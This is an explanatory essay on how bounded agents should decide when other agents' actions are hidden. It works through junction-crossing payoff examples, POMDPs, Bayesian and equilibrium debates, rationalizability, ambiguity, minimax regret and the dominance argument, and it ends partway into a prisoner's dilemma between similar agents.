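# How bounded agents should reason about the unobserved actions of other agents

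## Choosing when another agent's move is hidden

Agents often have to act without knowing what other agents have done, are doing or are about to do. A firm sets its advertising budget before it learns its rival's, and a driver enters a junction without a view of the side road. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, and game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on several agents, both address this problem. An agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of an objective, so a company or a computer program counts as well as a person. It faces partial observability when its observations do not determine the state of the world or what others have done. Real agents are also bounded, meaning that they lack the time, memory and computing power to consider every possibility.

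A simple example shows much of the difficulty. A driver wants to cross a junction, but a parked truck hides another car on the side road. The hidden car will either wait or go.

| | Other car waits | Other car goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver proceeds | 10 | −100 |
| Driver stops | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the driver. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the other car goes, proceeding has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, while stopping has an expected utility of 2. The driver should stop, even though the other car will probably wait. More generally, if p is the probability that the other car goes, the expected utility of proceeding is 10 − 110p, which is greater than 2 only when p is below about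 7.3%.

The hidden car's candidate actions are waiting and going, since the driver can't rule out either. The 90–10 split is the driver's belief, which is a probability distribution over whatever the driver is uncertain about. A trajectory is a sequence of states, actions and observations over time, and the trajectories that follow from one candidate action make up its branch. A policy (game theorists usually say strategy) is a rule that gives the driver's action for each history of observations the driver might have. Here the driver sees only a truck, so there is only one such history and the policy is either "proceed" or "stop". If the driver could also hear engines, one policy would be "stop on hearing an engine rev, otherwise proceed".

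The value of a policy depends on things that the policy itself cannot use. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, attach value to the whole trajectory of the system, hidden parts included, but define a policy only on the observable history. They then weight the value of each trajectory h by its probability under the policy π:

EV(π) = Σ V(h) × Pr(h | π), summed over all trajectories h.

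For "proceed", the sum has the same two terms as the calculation above. The driver would like to proceed if the other car waits and stop if it goes, but can't follow that policy because the two situations look the same from behind the wheel. Game theorists use the term "information set" for a set of situations that the agent who must act cannot tell apart.

### The formal model, and what a second agent does to it

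The usual model of a single agent in the driver's position is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At every step the world is in some state, which the agent may be unable to see. The agent acts and collects a reward, and the state changes with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. (That is the "Markov" part: earlier history adds nothing to the prediction.) The agent then receives an observation, which may be noisy or carry no information at all. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write the model as a tuple of six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

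- S is the set of states. The crossing has two that matter: the hidden car waits, or it goes.
- A is the set of the agent's own actions, here proceed and stop.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The crossing is over after one move, so T has no work to do in it.
- R gives the expected reward for each action in each state, which is the payoff table.
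- Ω is the set of possible observations. The driver has one, the view of the truck.
- O gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state that results. For the driver it is 1 whatever the hidden car does, so the view favours neither candidate action.

The agent also needs a starting belief, which in the crossing is the 90–10 split. In longer problems it revises the belief by Bayes's rule after every action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that if the belief is computed correctly, the agent needs no other record of the past, because further detail would add no information about the present state.

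The tuple has no separate element for a second agent, but T can account for that agent's actions. Boutilier and colleagues count another agent's action among "exogenous events", along with natural processes. In their running example of an office robot, mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, and they include that probability in T. T could also include the probability that a colleague moves the mail.

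*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) shows what this loses. It uses the tiger game, a standard POMDP in which a prize worth 10 lies behind one door and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. The player can open a door or listen for a growl, which subtracts 1 from the score, and mishears 15% of the time. Opening a door with a 10% chance of the tiger is worth −1 on average, calculated the same way as proceeding at the junction. Suppose a second player might open a door between one growl and the next. If the first player treats that as noise in T, two growls from the left are weaker evidence than before, because the tiger may have moved in between. The first player also cannot learn anything about the second, however long they play together, because the noise has fixed probabilities.

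An alternative, the interactive POMDP, expands the state to include both the physical state and a model of the other agent, which covers what that agent has observed and how its observations lead to its actions. The first agent holds beliefs about both and revises them. This helps when agents interact repeatedly, but their beliefs about each other's beliefs may nest without end, so in general only approximate solutions are computable.

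The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses an example to show how another agent differs from random noise. A fugitive must choose among three bridges. One is safe, one has falling rocks that kill 10% of the time, and one has cobras that kill 20% of the time. The fugitive can learn these two risks by watching the bridges, but can't predict in the same way where a pursuer with a gun will wait on the far bank. She is trying to guess which bridge the fugitive will pick, so any good reason for picking one is also a reason for her to wait there.

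Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), nevertheless holds that other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world". In his view, choosing when other agents are involved requires no special concept of rationality, and another agent's preferences matter only because they help predict what it will do. The two positions are compatible. Once the fugitive has a probability for each bridge, the calculation is the same as it is for rocks. But most of the problem is arriving at those probabilities, and the pursuer changes how the fugitive can do that.

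### Why timing does not matter

The hidden driver may have decided a second ago, may be deciding now, or may decide a second from now without seeing the junction. The standard theory treats these cases alike, though they feel different. The payoff table and the driver's information are the same in each, so the same beliefs call for the same choice.

Game theorists define simultaneous moves by what the players know rather than by when they act. In an example from the *Game Theory* entry, two firms that plan marketing campaigns months apart are playing a simultaneous-move game, provided that neither knows the other's commitment when it makes its own. *Representations of Games*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, draws a simultaneous game, rock-paper-scissors, as a sequence. Alice moves first in the diagram, and a line around Bob's three possible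 positions marks them as one information set. Bob's strategy must give the same action at all three, so he faces the same choice as if he and Alice moved at the same time.

A later move belongs with these cases only if the other agent cannot respond to one's own move. If the hidden driver will see the first car come past the truck and can still brake, the first driver's choice affects what the hidden driver does. The first driver then needs one probability of the hidden driver going for when the hidden driver sees a car come out, and another for when the hidden driver sees none. The standard theory also assumes that one's own choice is not evidence about an unseen choice, which some decision theorists dispute.

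### What an agent may be uncertain about

An agent can be uncertain about more than another agent's actions. Lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam's *Game Theory 2024* (2024) distinguish imperfect information from incomplete information. Imperfect information is uncertainty about the current state of play, including moves already made. In Battleship, for example, the players know the rules and the aims but not where the opponent's ships are. Incomplete information is uncertainty about the game itself, such as its payoffs, its rules or who else is in it, as when a buyer haggles without knowing the lowest price the seller would accept. The *Epistemic Foundations* entry adds strategic uncertainty, which concerns what the others will do, and higher-order uncertainty, which concerns what they are thinking, including about oneself.

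All of these can be present together at the junction. The driver does not see whether the other car has started to move (imperfect information) and does not know whether its driver is late for work (incomplete information). Even a complete account of the other driver's situation might not determine what he will do. He also may or may not suspect that someone is behind the truck.

In a single encounter, the driver needs only the overall probability that the other car will go. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that in a game played once, a player's opinions about everything except the opponent's behaviour are irrelevant, because the player can average over them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the other driver is in a hurry, that hurried drivers go 40% of the time, and that others go 2.5% of the time. The chance that the other car goes is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 10%, so the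 driver stops, as before. The separate probabilities matter if the two will meet again, because a car that went today probably has a hurried driver and is therefore more likely to go tomorrow.

### Why one guess, or an average, can mislead

An agent that simplifies further and plans only for the other agent's most likely action would wrongly proceed at the junction. The other car will most likely wait, and proceeding is best if it does, but the small probability of a very large loss gives proceeding an expected utility of −1, compared with 2 for stopping. Planning this way also ignores the agent's own uncertainty, as Kaelbling and colleagues stress. A lost robot may do best to look for a landmark, but it has no reason to look for one if it acts as though its most likely location were certain.

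Engineers still use the rule. The robot in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) predicts six possible paths for each pedestrian over the next four seconds, assigns each path a weight, and plans around the most probable one. The predictions refresh about three times a second, which limits the risk because a slow robot can often correct a bad guess, though a driver halfway across a junction may not be able to. The planner in *CogDrive* (2025) uses more computation to avoid relying on one guess, and requires its short-term path to be safe against every predicted behaviour of the surrounding vehicles.

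Averaging the candidate actions can make a prediction worse, even though it looks more cautious. If a pedestrian is equally likely to step one metre left or one metre right, the average prediction is that they will stand still in the middle, where they will not be. A robot that swerves around that spot may hit them on either side. Learned predictors make this mistake when they are limited to one answer. The network in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), limited to one trajectory for a car at an intersection, predicted roughly the mean of driving straight on and turning right. When allowed two trajectories, it separated them. Averaging can also spoil an agent's choice of its own action. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* that a robot which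 averages a left and a right detour around an obstacle heads into the obstacle.

Expected utility also takes an average, but of utilities rather than behaviours. The driver works out the utility of proceeding if the car waits and if it goes, then averages the two, weighted by probability. Averaging the behaviours first would have the driver plan for a car that has moved a tenth of the way into the junction.

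### What it means to be bounded

Two candidate actions are easy to consider separately, but in busy traffic the combinations multiply quickly. If four other agents each have three candidate actions at each of five steps, there are twenty choices and 3 to the power 20, or about 3.5 billion, joint sequences. A computer that evaluated a million of them per second would need 58 minutes, and a sixth step would multiply the work by 81.

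An agent has far more possible policies than sequences of actions. If it chooses among three actions at each of five steps and receives one of two observations between steps, it can have 31 different histories when it acts. A policy assigns an action to each history, so a single agent has 3 to the power 31 possible policies, or over 600 trillion.

Faster hardware moves these limits only a little. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares planning problems over a fixed number of steps. When one agent sees the full state, computing time needs to grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. When the state is hidden from that agent, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. When two or more agents share a goal but each has only its own observations, the problem provably has no polynomial-time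 algorithm, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time. These results concern exact optima in the hardest instances and do not rule out good approximations. Boutilier and colleagues describe planners that accept any plan whose chance of success exceeds a threshold.

An agent can consider fewer possibilities by predicting each vehicle separately. Many of the systems surveyed in *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications* (Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues, 2019) do this. In the traffic example, that leaves four lists of 243 sequences, 972 in all. But vehicles react to one another, and separate lists cannot show that one car brakes because another did.

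Limits on memory can hide an agent's own past moves from it. In Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's example, an absent-minded driver gets 4 for leaving a motorway at the second exit, 0 for leaving at the first, and 1 for driving past both. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. Before setting out, his best plan without randomising is to drive past every exit, which guarantees him 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so he calculates that leaving is worth 2 on average and wants to abandon the plan. Theorists still disagree about how he should reason.

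The junction example was easy because it supplied the 10%. It left open where such a number should come from and whether an agent may reasonably decline to give one. The calculation also kept the number the same whichever action the driver considered, which is questionable if the two drivers think alike. People who face a hidden move may not calculate this way at all. Another question is how much a driver can infer about the hidden car from brake lights reflected in a shop window, and how that changes if the hidden car's driver is trying to predict the first driver. After a crash, a court may ask what would have happened had the driver stopped. When deciding what to do, the driver needs a single plan that works in both cases until the driver can tell which one is real. In heavy traffic there are several billion cases, and the driver also needs a principle for deciding which to ignore.

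## Whether to put probabilities on another agent's choice

Unlike the driver in the crossing example, a driver on a real road has to estimate the probability first. Bayesian decision theorists hold that every agent can do this and should act on the result. Some game theorists object that predicting a rational opponent is a different task from predicting the weather. Other critics doubt that an agent who knows almost nothing about the opponent can justify any particular number.

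### The Bayesian position

The Bayesian argument begins with Stalnaker's claim that another agent's act is a fact about the world like any other. Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, builds this into the formal model by counting the other players' possible actions among the possible states of the world. The driver's table therefore lists the hidden car's waiting or going as states, just as it would list ice on the road. The driver then assigns probabilities to these states. Spohn remarks that an agent often needs nothing more, because in daily routines people treat one another as reliable automata. In his view, game theory proper starts when one agent reasons about another's aims and beliefs to predict what it will do.

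The next premise is that uncertainty about a fact should take the form of probabilities, and the usual argument for it is about bets. Suppose the driver would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the hidden car goes, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it waits. A driver who buys both tickets pays $1.20 and gets back $1, whatever the car does. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent avoids all sure losses of this kind exactly when its bets fit some probability distribution. The same proof applies to bets on a person's choice as to bets on the weather.

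But the sure-loss argument does not show that the agent must have one exact probability. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, point out that this requires the further assumption that for every bet there is a price at which the agent would take either side. A driver who would buy the first ticket for up to 5 cents, sell it for 12 cents or more, and do nothing in between is also safe from sure loss. That driver has a range of probabilities, from 5% to 12%.

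The last premise is that a rational agent maximises expected utility under its probabilities. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, drew out its implications for game theory, where most work since the 1940s had gone into "solution concepts", rules for identifying what rational players will do in a given game. In their view, summarised in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, no norm of rationality determines how a player should arrive at probabilities for the others' moves. Whether the others are rational, what they want and what they think of the player are empirical questions, and the player should use any evidence about how they have behaved.

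For Kadane and Larkey, one of game theory's main distinctions, between zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss) and other games, is then unimportant, but whether a game is played once or repeatedly matters more than usual.

### Harsanyi's reply

The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this approach means "throwing away an important piece of information", that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In his view, solution concepts precisely define rational behavior among people who expect it of each other. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect full rationality.

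A shopkeeper who knows that a rival pays $5 for each unit, and that the rival wants to make money, should think the rival more likely to charge $8 than $3.

Kadane and Larkey argued in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983) that researchers often confuse claims about how people should decide with claims about how they do. An agent needs the first kind to choose its own action and the second to predict an opponent's. A Bayesian shopkeeper with good reason to think the rival rational should include that in its probabilities. But if the rival is clearing stock before closing down, $3 may be the best guess after all.

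The dispute is then about whether assuming that players are rational determines what to expect of them. According to *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* (Nau, 2011), subjective probability theory permits any beliefs that are consistent with one another, while game theory holds that equilibrium should dictate them, often uniquely. Harsanyi had earlier claimed that the players' utilities and their mutual expectation of rationality determine their probabilities for each other's actions. Spohn found no argument for that claim. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had also proposed a procedure that starts from initial probabilities and adjusts them step by step until they form an equilibrium. Spohn asks why a player with well-informed initial probabilities should change them without new evidence.

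Alvin Roth and Françoise Schoumaker joined the exchange with *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1983). Their earlier paper, *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982), describes an experiment that bears directly on the question. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize. The prize was $40 for one player and $10 for the other. Each player demanded a number of tickets. If the demands added up to more than 100, each player then either repeated the demand or accepted what the other had offered, without seeing the other's choice. If both repeated their demands, both got nothing.

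Suppose the $40 player demands 50 tickets and the $10 player demands 80. The $40 player can accept 20 for certain, or repeat the demand and get 50 if the other player accepts and nothing if the other repeats too. Repeating is better if the chance that the other repeats is below 60%. For the $10 player, who can accept 50 or repeat the demand for 80, the limit is 37.5%. In Harsanyi's theory, the players' probabilities come from these limits. Both players foresee that the one with the lower limit will accept, so the $10 player should accept 50.

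Thirty students, in three groups of ten, played 25 rounds each. In two of the groups, the first fifteen opponents were computer programs that the students thought were people. One group's programs pushed for a 20–80 split of the tickets, which gives both players the same expected money ($8), and the other group's pushed for 50–50. In the last ten rounds, everyone played against people from their own group and saw a summary of the opponent's recent record. In rounds that ended in agreement, the $40 players averaged 27% of the tickets in the 20–80 group, 50% in the 50–50 group, and 43% in the group that had never played against a program. The gaps did not shrink over the ten rounds.

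All three groups played the same game, so players could not have derived their expectations from its payoffs and rules alone, which supports Kadane and Larkey. But the players' expectations also kept being correct, and Roth and Schoumaker describe the results as different stable equilibria of one game. A theory like Harsanyi's could describe the outcome each group reached but could not predict which outcome that would be. The experiment, with ten people to a group, shows that such expectations can sustain themselves, but not how often they do so outside a laboratory.

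### Getting a number

*Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983), another response to the exchange, proposed models in which competitors are only partly guided by rational analysis. A later research programme, adversarial risk analysis, does this more systematically. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) take one agent's point of view and build a probability distribution over the opponent's actions from that agent's beliefs about what the opponent wants, knows and can do.

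Their main example is a sealed-bid auction for a rare book. Daphne, the bidder they advise, should pick the bid x that maximises (v − x)F(x), where v is what the book is worth to her and F(x) is her probability of winning with that bid. If the book is worth $175 to her and she thinks her rival Apollo's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $120 and $180, her best bid is $147.50. Bidding higher would win more often, but the smaller profit from each win would outweigh the gain.

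For more complicated problems, Banks and colleagues use simulation. The driver at the junction could imagine a thousand people who might be driving the hidden car, varying how hurried they are, how much they fear a crash and how strongly they suspect someone is coming, and work out the best action for each. If 100 of them would go, the probability that the hidden car goes is 10%. The method also covers uncertainty about how the opponent decides. The driver can assign one probability to "he is playing an equilibrium strategy" and another to "he does what he did last time", so that Harsanyi's information gets as much weight as the evidence warrants.

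This takes a lot of work because each imagined driver needs beliefs about the first driver, who may need beliefs about those beliefs. Banks and colleagues say the mathematics can get as complex as in game theory. They also list familiar objections to equilibrium analysis, such as that it assumes players know each other's beliefs and that it often gives several answers with no rule for choosing among them, but they don't think any of these is decisive.

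### What rationality rules out

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what an agent can conclude from Harsanyi's information. A best response is a policy that maximises expected utility given a belief about the others' policies. Bernheim and Pearce call a policy *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability only to rationalizable policies of the others. So the agent may believe anything about the others that is compatible with their being rational, with their thinking everyone else rational, and so on without end.

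For two players, there is a mechanical way to find the rationalizable actions. An action is strictly dominated if some other action, or some random mixture of actions, gives the player more whatever the opponent does. Nobody who maximises expected utility takes such an action, under any belief. One deletes all the strictly dominated actions, looks for any that have become dominated in the smaller game, and continues until none are left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through this game, in which Ann's payoff comes first in each cell and Bob's second:

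| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann: top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

1. Right always gives Bob 0, and left gives him at least 1. If Bob is rational, he does not play right.
2. With right gone, bottom always gives Ann 0, and both top and middle give her at least 1. If Ann is rational and believes that Bob is, she does not play bottom.
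3. In the four cells that remain, top is best for Ann if she expects left, and middle is best if she expects centre. Bob does best with left against top and with centre against middle. The deletions stop.

Harsanyi's information can therefore change a choice. If Ann thought Bob had a 50% chance of choosing right and a 25% chance of choosing each of the other two columns, bottom would be her best action, with an expected utility of 2 against 1.5 for middle and 1 for top. Once she takes Bob to be rational, she must abandon that belief. But she may still give left any probability from 0 to 1, and her best action depends on that probability. Spohn gives one example in which four levels of assumptions about each other's rationality determine one player's choice and a fifth determines the other's, and another in which no number of levels eliminates anything. He knows of no plausible rule of inductive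 reasoning that would narrow the probabilities further.

At the junction, knowing that the hidden driver is rational rules out neither of his choices. Suppose he has the same payoffs as the first driver: 2 for waiting, 10 for going if the other driver stops, and −100 for going if the other driver proceeds. His best choice is to go if he expects the first driver to stop, and to wait if he expects the first driver to proceed. The first driver therefore can't tell from the hidden driver's rationality whether the chance of his going is 1% or 90%.

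With three or more players, the agent's beliefs about how the others' choices are correlated can matter too. In another example from the encyclopedia, Charles bets on Ann, who picks up or down, and Bob, who picks left or right. One bet pays Charles 3 if Ann picks up, and another pays 3 if she picks down. A third pays 2 if the choices are up and left, or down and right. If Charles thinks each of those two combinations has probability 1/2, the third bet is best, with an expected utility of 2 against 1.5 for each of the others.

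If he thinks Ann and Bob choose independently, the third bet is never best, because if Ann's more likely action has probability m, betting on it is worth 3m and the third bet is worth at most 2m. Game theorists therefore distinguish independent from correlated rationalizability. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) shows that common knowledge of rationality leads to the correlated kind.

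### Nash equilibrium and correct beliefs

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. In Ann and Bob's game, top with left and middle with centre are both Nash equilibria. Top with centre is not, though both actions are rationalizable. Ann may play top because she expects left, while Bob plays centre because he expects middle. Each chooses sensibly given a mistaken belief, and both get 1 when they could have had 3.

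A Nash equilibrium needs beliefs to be correct as well as reasonable. According to the encyclopedia, two players will be in equilibrium if each is rational and right about what the other is doing. Common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient. Equilibrium is therefore a strong assumption about a hidden move, because each player must be right about a choice they cannot see. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, notes that each player has reason to play their part only if they expect the other to do the same, and calls this reasoning "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

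Players can get the correct beliefs from something outside the game. On most roads, both drivers know from a priority rule who waits. Roth and Schoumaker's players had fifteen rounds of experience. Spohn thinks the evidence has to come from a source like these, because a single game doesn't contain it.

Some games have an equilibrium only if the players may use mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to actions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability one half. On the older reading, each player tosses the coin so that the opponent can't guess the result. Spohn objects that choosing at random between actions never has higher expected utility than choosing the best of them, and that in a single game with hidden moves the opponent can't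 find out the choice anyway. He accepts that randomizing makes sense in repeated play, where an opponent may spot a pattern. The older reading also fits poorly where players want to coordinate and would gladly announce what they are going to do.

Many theorists now interpret the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium as the other players' uncertainty. The junction game with equal payoffs has a mixed equilibrium in which each driver goes with probability 8/110, or about 7.3%. On this interpretation, neither driver randomises. The hidden driver has already decided whether to go or wait, and 7.3% is the first driver's belief that he has decided to go. This is also the break-even point from the crossing example, where proceeding and stopping are both worth 2, so a driver who holds exactly the equilibrium belief has no reason to prefer either action.

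Harsanyi explained in 1973 how uncertainty about another player's choice might arise. If each player's payoffs vary slightly with a mood that only that player knows, each can make a definite choice that looks random to the other. Spohn objects that the players would have to know the probabilities of each other's moods, which is more than professional psychologists know.

### Attempts at reconciliation

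Aumann tried to show that the Bayesian and equilibrium views of games are compatible. He treats every player's choice as part of the unknown state of the world and assumes common knowledge that all players maximise expected utility. He also assumes a common prior, meaning that players with the same information would have the same probabilities. Their choices then form a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a private suggestion, the suggestions may be linked, and nobody gains by departing from their own. For example, if a traffic light picks one of the two cars at random and shows it green, neither driver does better by disobeying. Each driver's average payoff is 6, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium.

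The argument here relies heavily on the assumption of a common prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls this assumption controversial. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that correlated equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of Bayesian rationality. Kadane and Larkey's agent, who relies on personal evidence and opinion, has no obvious reason to accept a common prior.

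Nau and McCardle avoid assuming it by extending de Finetti's betting argument to groups. By choosing one action over another, a player in effect accepts a bet on what the others will do. An outside observer could take the other side of all the players' bets, and Nau and McCardle require that the players never choose a combination of actions that lets the observer profit with no risk of loss. The combinations that meet this requirement are exactly those with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. At the junction, though, every combination meets it, including the crash, because the mixed equilibrium gives each one positive probability.

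### Deciding without a single probability

A driver may be able to decide without settling on a single probability. If the chance that the hidden car goes is certainly between 1% and 5%, proceeding is best, because the whole range is below the break-even point of 7.3%. If it is between 10% and 40%, stopping is best. The decision is harder when the range includes the break-even point.

Maximin and minimax regret are decision rules that use no probabilities. Under maximin, the agent picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret is the difference between its payoff and the highest payoff the agent could have got, given what the other agent did. In the original crossing example, a driver following either rule stops, because proceeding has a worst payoff of −100 and a largest regret of 102,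 while stopping has a worst payoff of 2 and a largest regret of 8.

The rules disagree if the collision would be minor. With a crash payoff of −4 instead of −100, the table becomes:

| | Other car waits | Other car goes | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver proceeds | 10 | −4 | −4 | 6 |
| Driver stops | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A driver who follows maximin still stops. One who follows minimax regret proceeds, because stopping could waste 8 and proceeding could cost only 6.

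Neither rule uses evidence about what the other driver will do. With these payoffs, proceeding has the higher expected utility if the other car is less than 57% likely to go. But a maximin driver would still stop after watching a thousand cars wait, and a minimax-regret driver would still proceed after watching a thousand cars go.

Adding an option the agent won't use can also change which action minimax regret recommends. Suppose the driver could reverse, which is worth 0 if the other car waits and 5 if it goes. The largest regrets become 9 for proceeding, 8 for stopping and 10 for reversing, so the driver now stops instead of proceeding, although the payoffs of those two actions haven't changed.

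Spohn has a different objection to maximin. The payoffs in a table are usually averages themselves. The −4, for example, might stand for a 96% chance of a near miss worth 0 and a 4% chance of a serious crash worth −100. A maximin driver averages over how bad the collision will be but assumes the worst about the other car, and Spohn asks what justifies the difference. Maximin has a rationale in zero-sum games, where whatever helps the opponent hurts the agent, but this game isn't zero-sum, because the hidden driver doesn't want a crash either.

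Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, published in 1989, is a partial answer. The agent has a set of probabilities, finds each action's lowest expected utility over the set, and chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. If the driver's set runs from 2% to 10% and a crash is again worth −100, proceeding is worth −1 at worst, and the driver stops. If evidence narrows the set to between 2% and 6%, proceeding is worth at least 3.4, and the driver goes. A set with one member gives ordinary expected utility, and a set with every probability from 0 to 1 gives maximin. The same rule therefore covers both dice, for which the agent can use a single probability, and strangers, for which it can use a wide range. Evidence matters because it narrows the range, but the rule doesn't specify how wide the range should be.

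### Ambiguity about opponents

When an agent has no single probability for an event, economists call its uncertainty ambiguity. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang brought ambiguity into game theory in 1994 with a version of Nash equilibrium in which players are not fully confident in their beliefs about each other. They represent those beliefs with "non-additive" probabilities, which can add up to less than 1, and players put the missing weight on an action's worst payoff. In the simplest version, an agent with confidence c values an action at c times its expected utility plus (1 − c) times its worst payoff.

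A driver thinks the hidden car has a 5% chance of going. If the driver is fully confident in that estimate, proceeding is worth 4.5, more than the 2 from stopping. At 95% confidence, proceeding is worth 0.95 × 4.5 + 0.05 × (−100) = −0.725, so the driver stops. The choice changes at about 97.6% confidence, because when one outcome is this bad, a slight doubt about the estimate matters more than the estimate itself.

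Dow and Werlang found that players may choose maximin actions that are not rationalizable in the usual sense. They also studied the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When two players meet exactly twice, the standard argument is that both will defect in the second round whatever happens, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the first. Dow and Werlang showed that this argument fails when there is enough ambiguity about the opponent. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey extended the approach to any number of players in 2000. Their equilibria are close to Nash equilibria when there is little ambiguity and approach maximin when confidence is low. Rothe uses beliefs of the same type for players who do not know whether their opponents are rational. Harsanyi had accused Kadane and Larkey of discarding information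 about opponents' rationality.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass turned minimax regret into a rule for games, and their best-known example is the traveller's dilemma. An airline has lost identical suitcases belonging to two travellers and asks each to name a value from $2 to $100. Both receive the lower of the two amounts, but whoever named less gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. If both name the same amount, each receives it. Naming $100 is never a best response, because some lower claim always earns more. Once $100 is ruled out, $99 is ruled out for the same reason, and so on until $2 is the only rationalizable claim, although two travellers who both named $100 would each get $100.

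Halpern and Pass keep only the claims that minimise the largest regret, which is the most a claim can fall short of the best possible reply, and then repeat the step on those claims. A claim of $96 or more can fall at most $3 short, and every lower claim can fall short by more, so the first round leaves $96 to $100. If both travellers are limited to those amounts, $97 has a largest regret of $2 and the other four have $3, so only $97 remains.

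One may ask why a traveller who assumes nothing about the other in the first round should assume in the second that the other minimises regret. The procedure also uses no evidence about what the other traveller will do. Someone who has good reason to think the other will name $50 should name $49 and collect $51, while a claim of $97 earns $48. Still, whatever the other traveller names, a claim of $97 earns at most $3 less than the best reply. A claim of $2 never earns more than $4, and against a traveller who names $100 it earns $97 less than the best reply.

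## Whether the other agent's action depends on one's own

An agent doesn't need a probability for the other's move when one action is better whatever the other does. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea its best-known form in 1954, in a passage that also appears as *The sure-thing principle* (2012). In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property whose appeal depends partly on who wins the next presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. Savage concludes that he should buy, although he doesn't know who will win.

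The general rule is the sure-thing principle. If an agent would take an action on learning that an event has happened, and would also take it on learning that it has not, the agent should take the action without knowing which is true. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) reports that Savage introduced the principle to show that preferences among actions could supply the axioms for Bayesian statistics. People often violate the principle in experiments.

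When the event is another agent's move, the same reasoning becomes the dominance argument: if one action is best against each of the other's candidate actions, the agent should take it. The argument has three premises:

- The cases cover everything the other agent might do.
- The payoffs in each case are correct, and the same action has the highest payoff in all of them.
- The agent's own choice makes no difference to how likely each case is.

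The independence premise fails most often. Suppose a driver at the junction can sound the horn before proceeding, which lowers the driver's utility by 1 because the noise wakes the neighbours.

| | Other car waits | Other car goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver proceeds silently | 10 | −100 |
| Driver sounds the horn and proceeds | 9 | −101 |

Silence is better by 1 in both columns, so a driver who reasons case by case never uses the horn. But suppose the horn cuts the chance that the hidden car goes from 10% to 1%. Sounding it and proceeding is then worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × (−101) = 7.9, while proceeding silently is worth −1 and stopping is worth 2. Under Pearl's causal version of the principle, an action that is better in every case is better overall, provided that it doesn't change the probabilities of the cases.

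Nobody disputes the horn example, because the hidden driver hears the horn and reacts. Decision theorists disagree about actions that are evidence of what the other agent does but do not affect it.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual test. These are one agent's payoffs, and the other agent's are the mirror image:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
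| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is better by 1 in each column. Now suppose the two agents are very alike, perhaps because they run nearly the same program, and they choose in separate rooms. Whichever action one agent takes, the other takes the same one with probability q.

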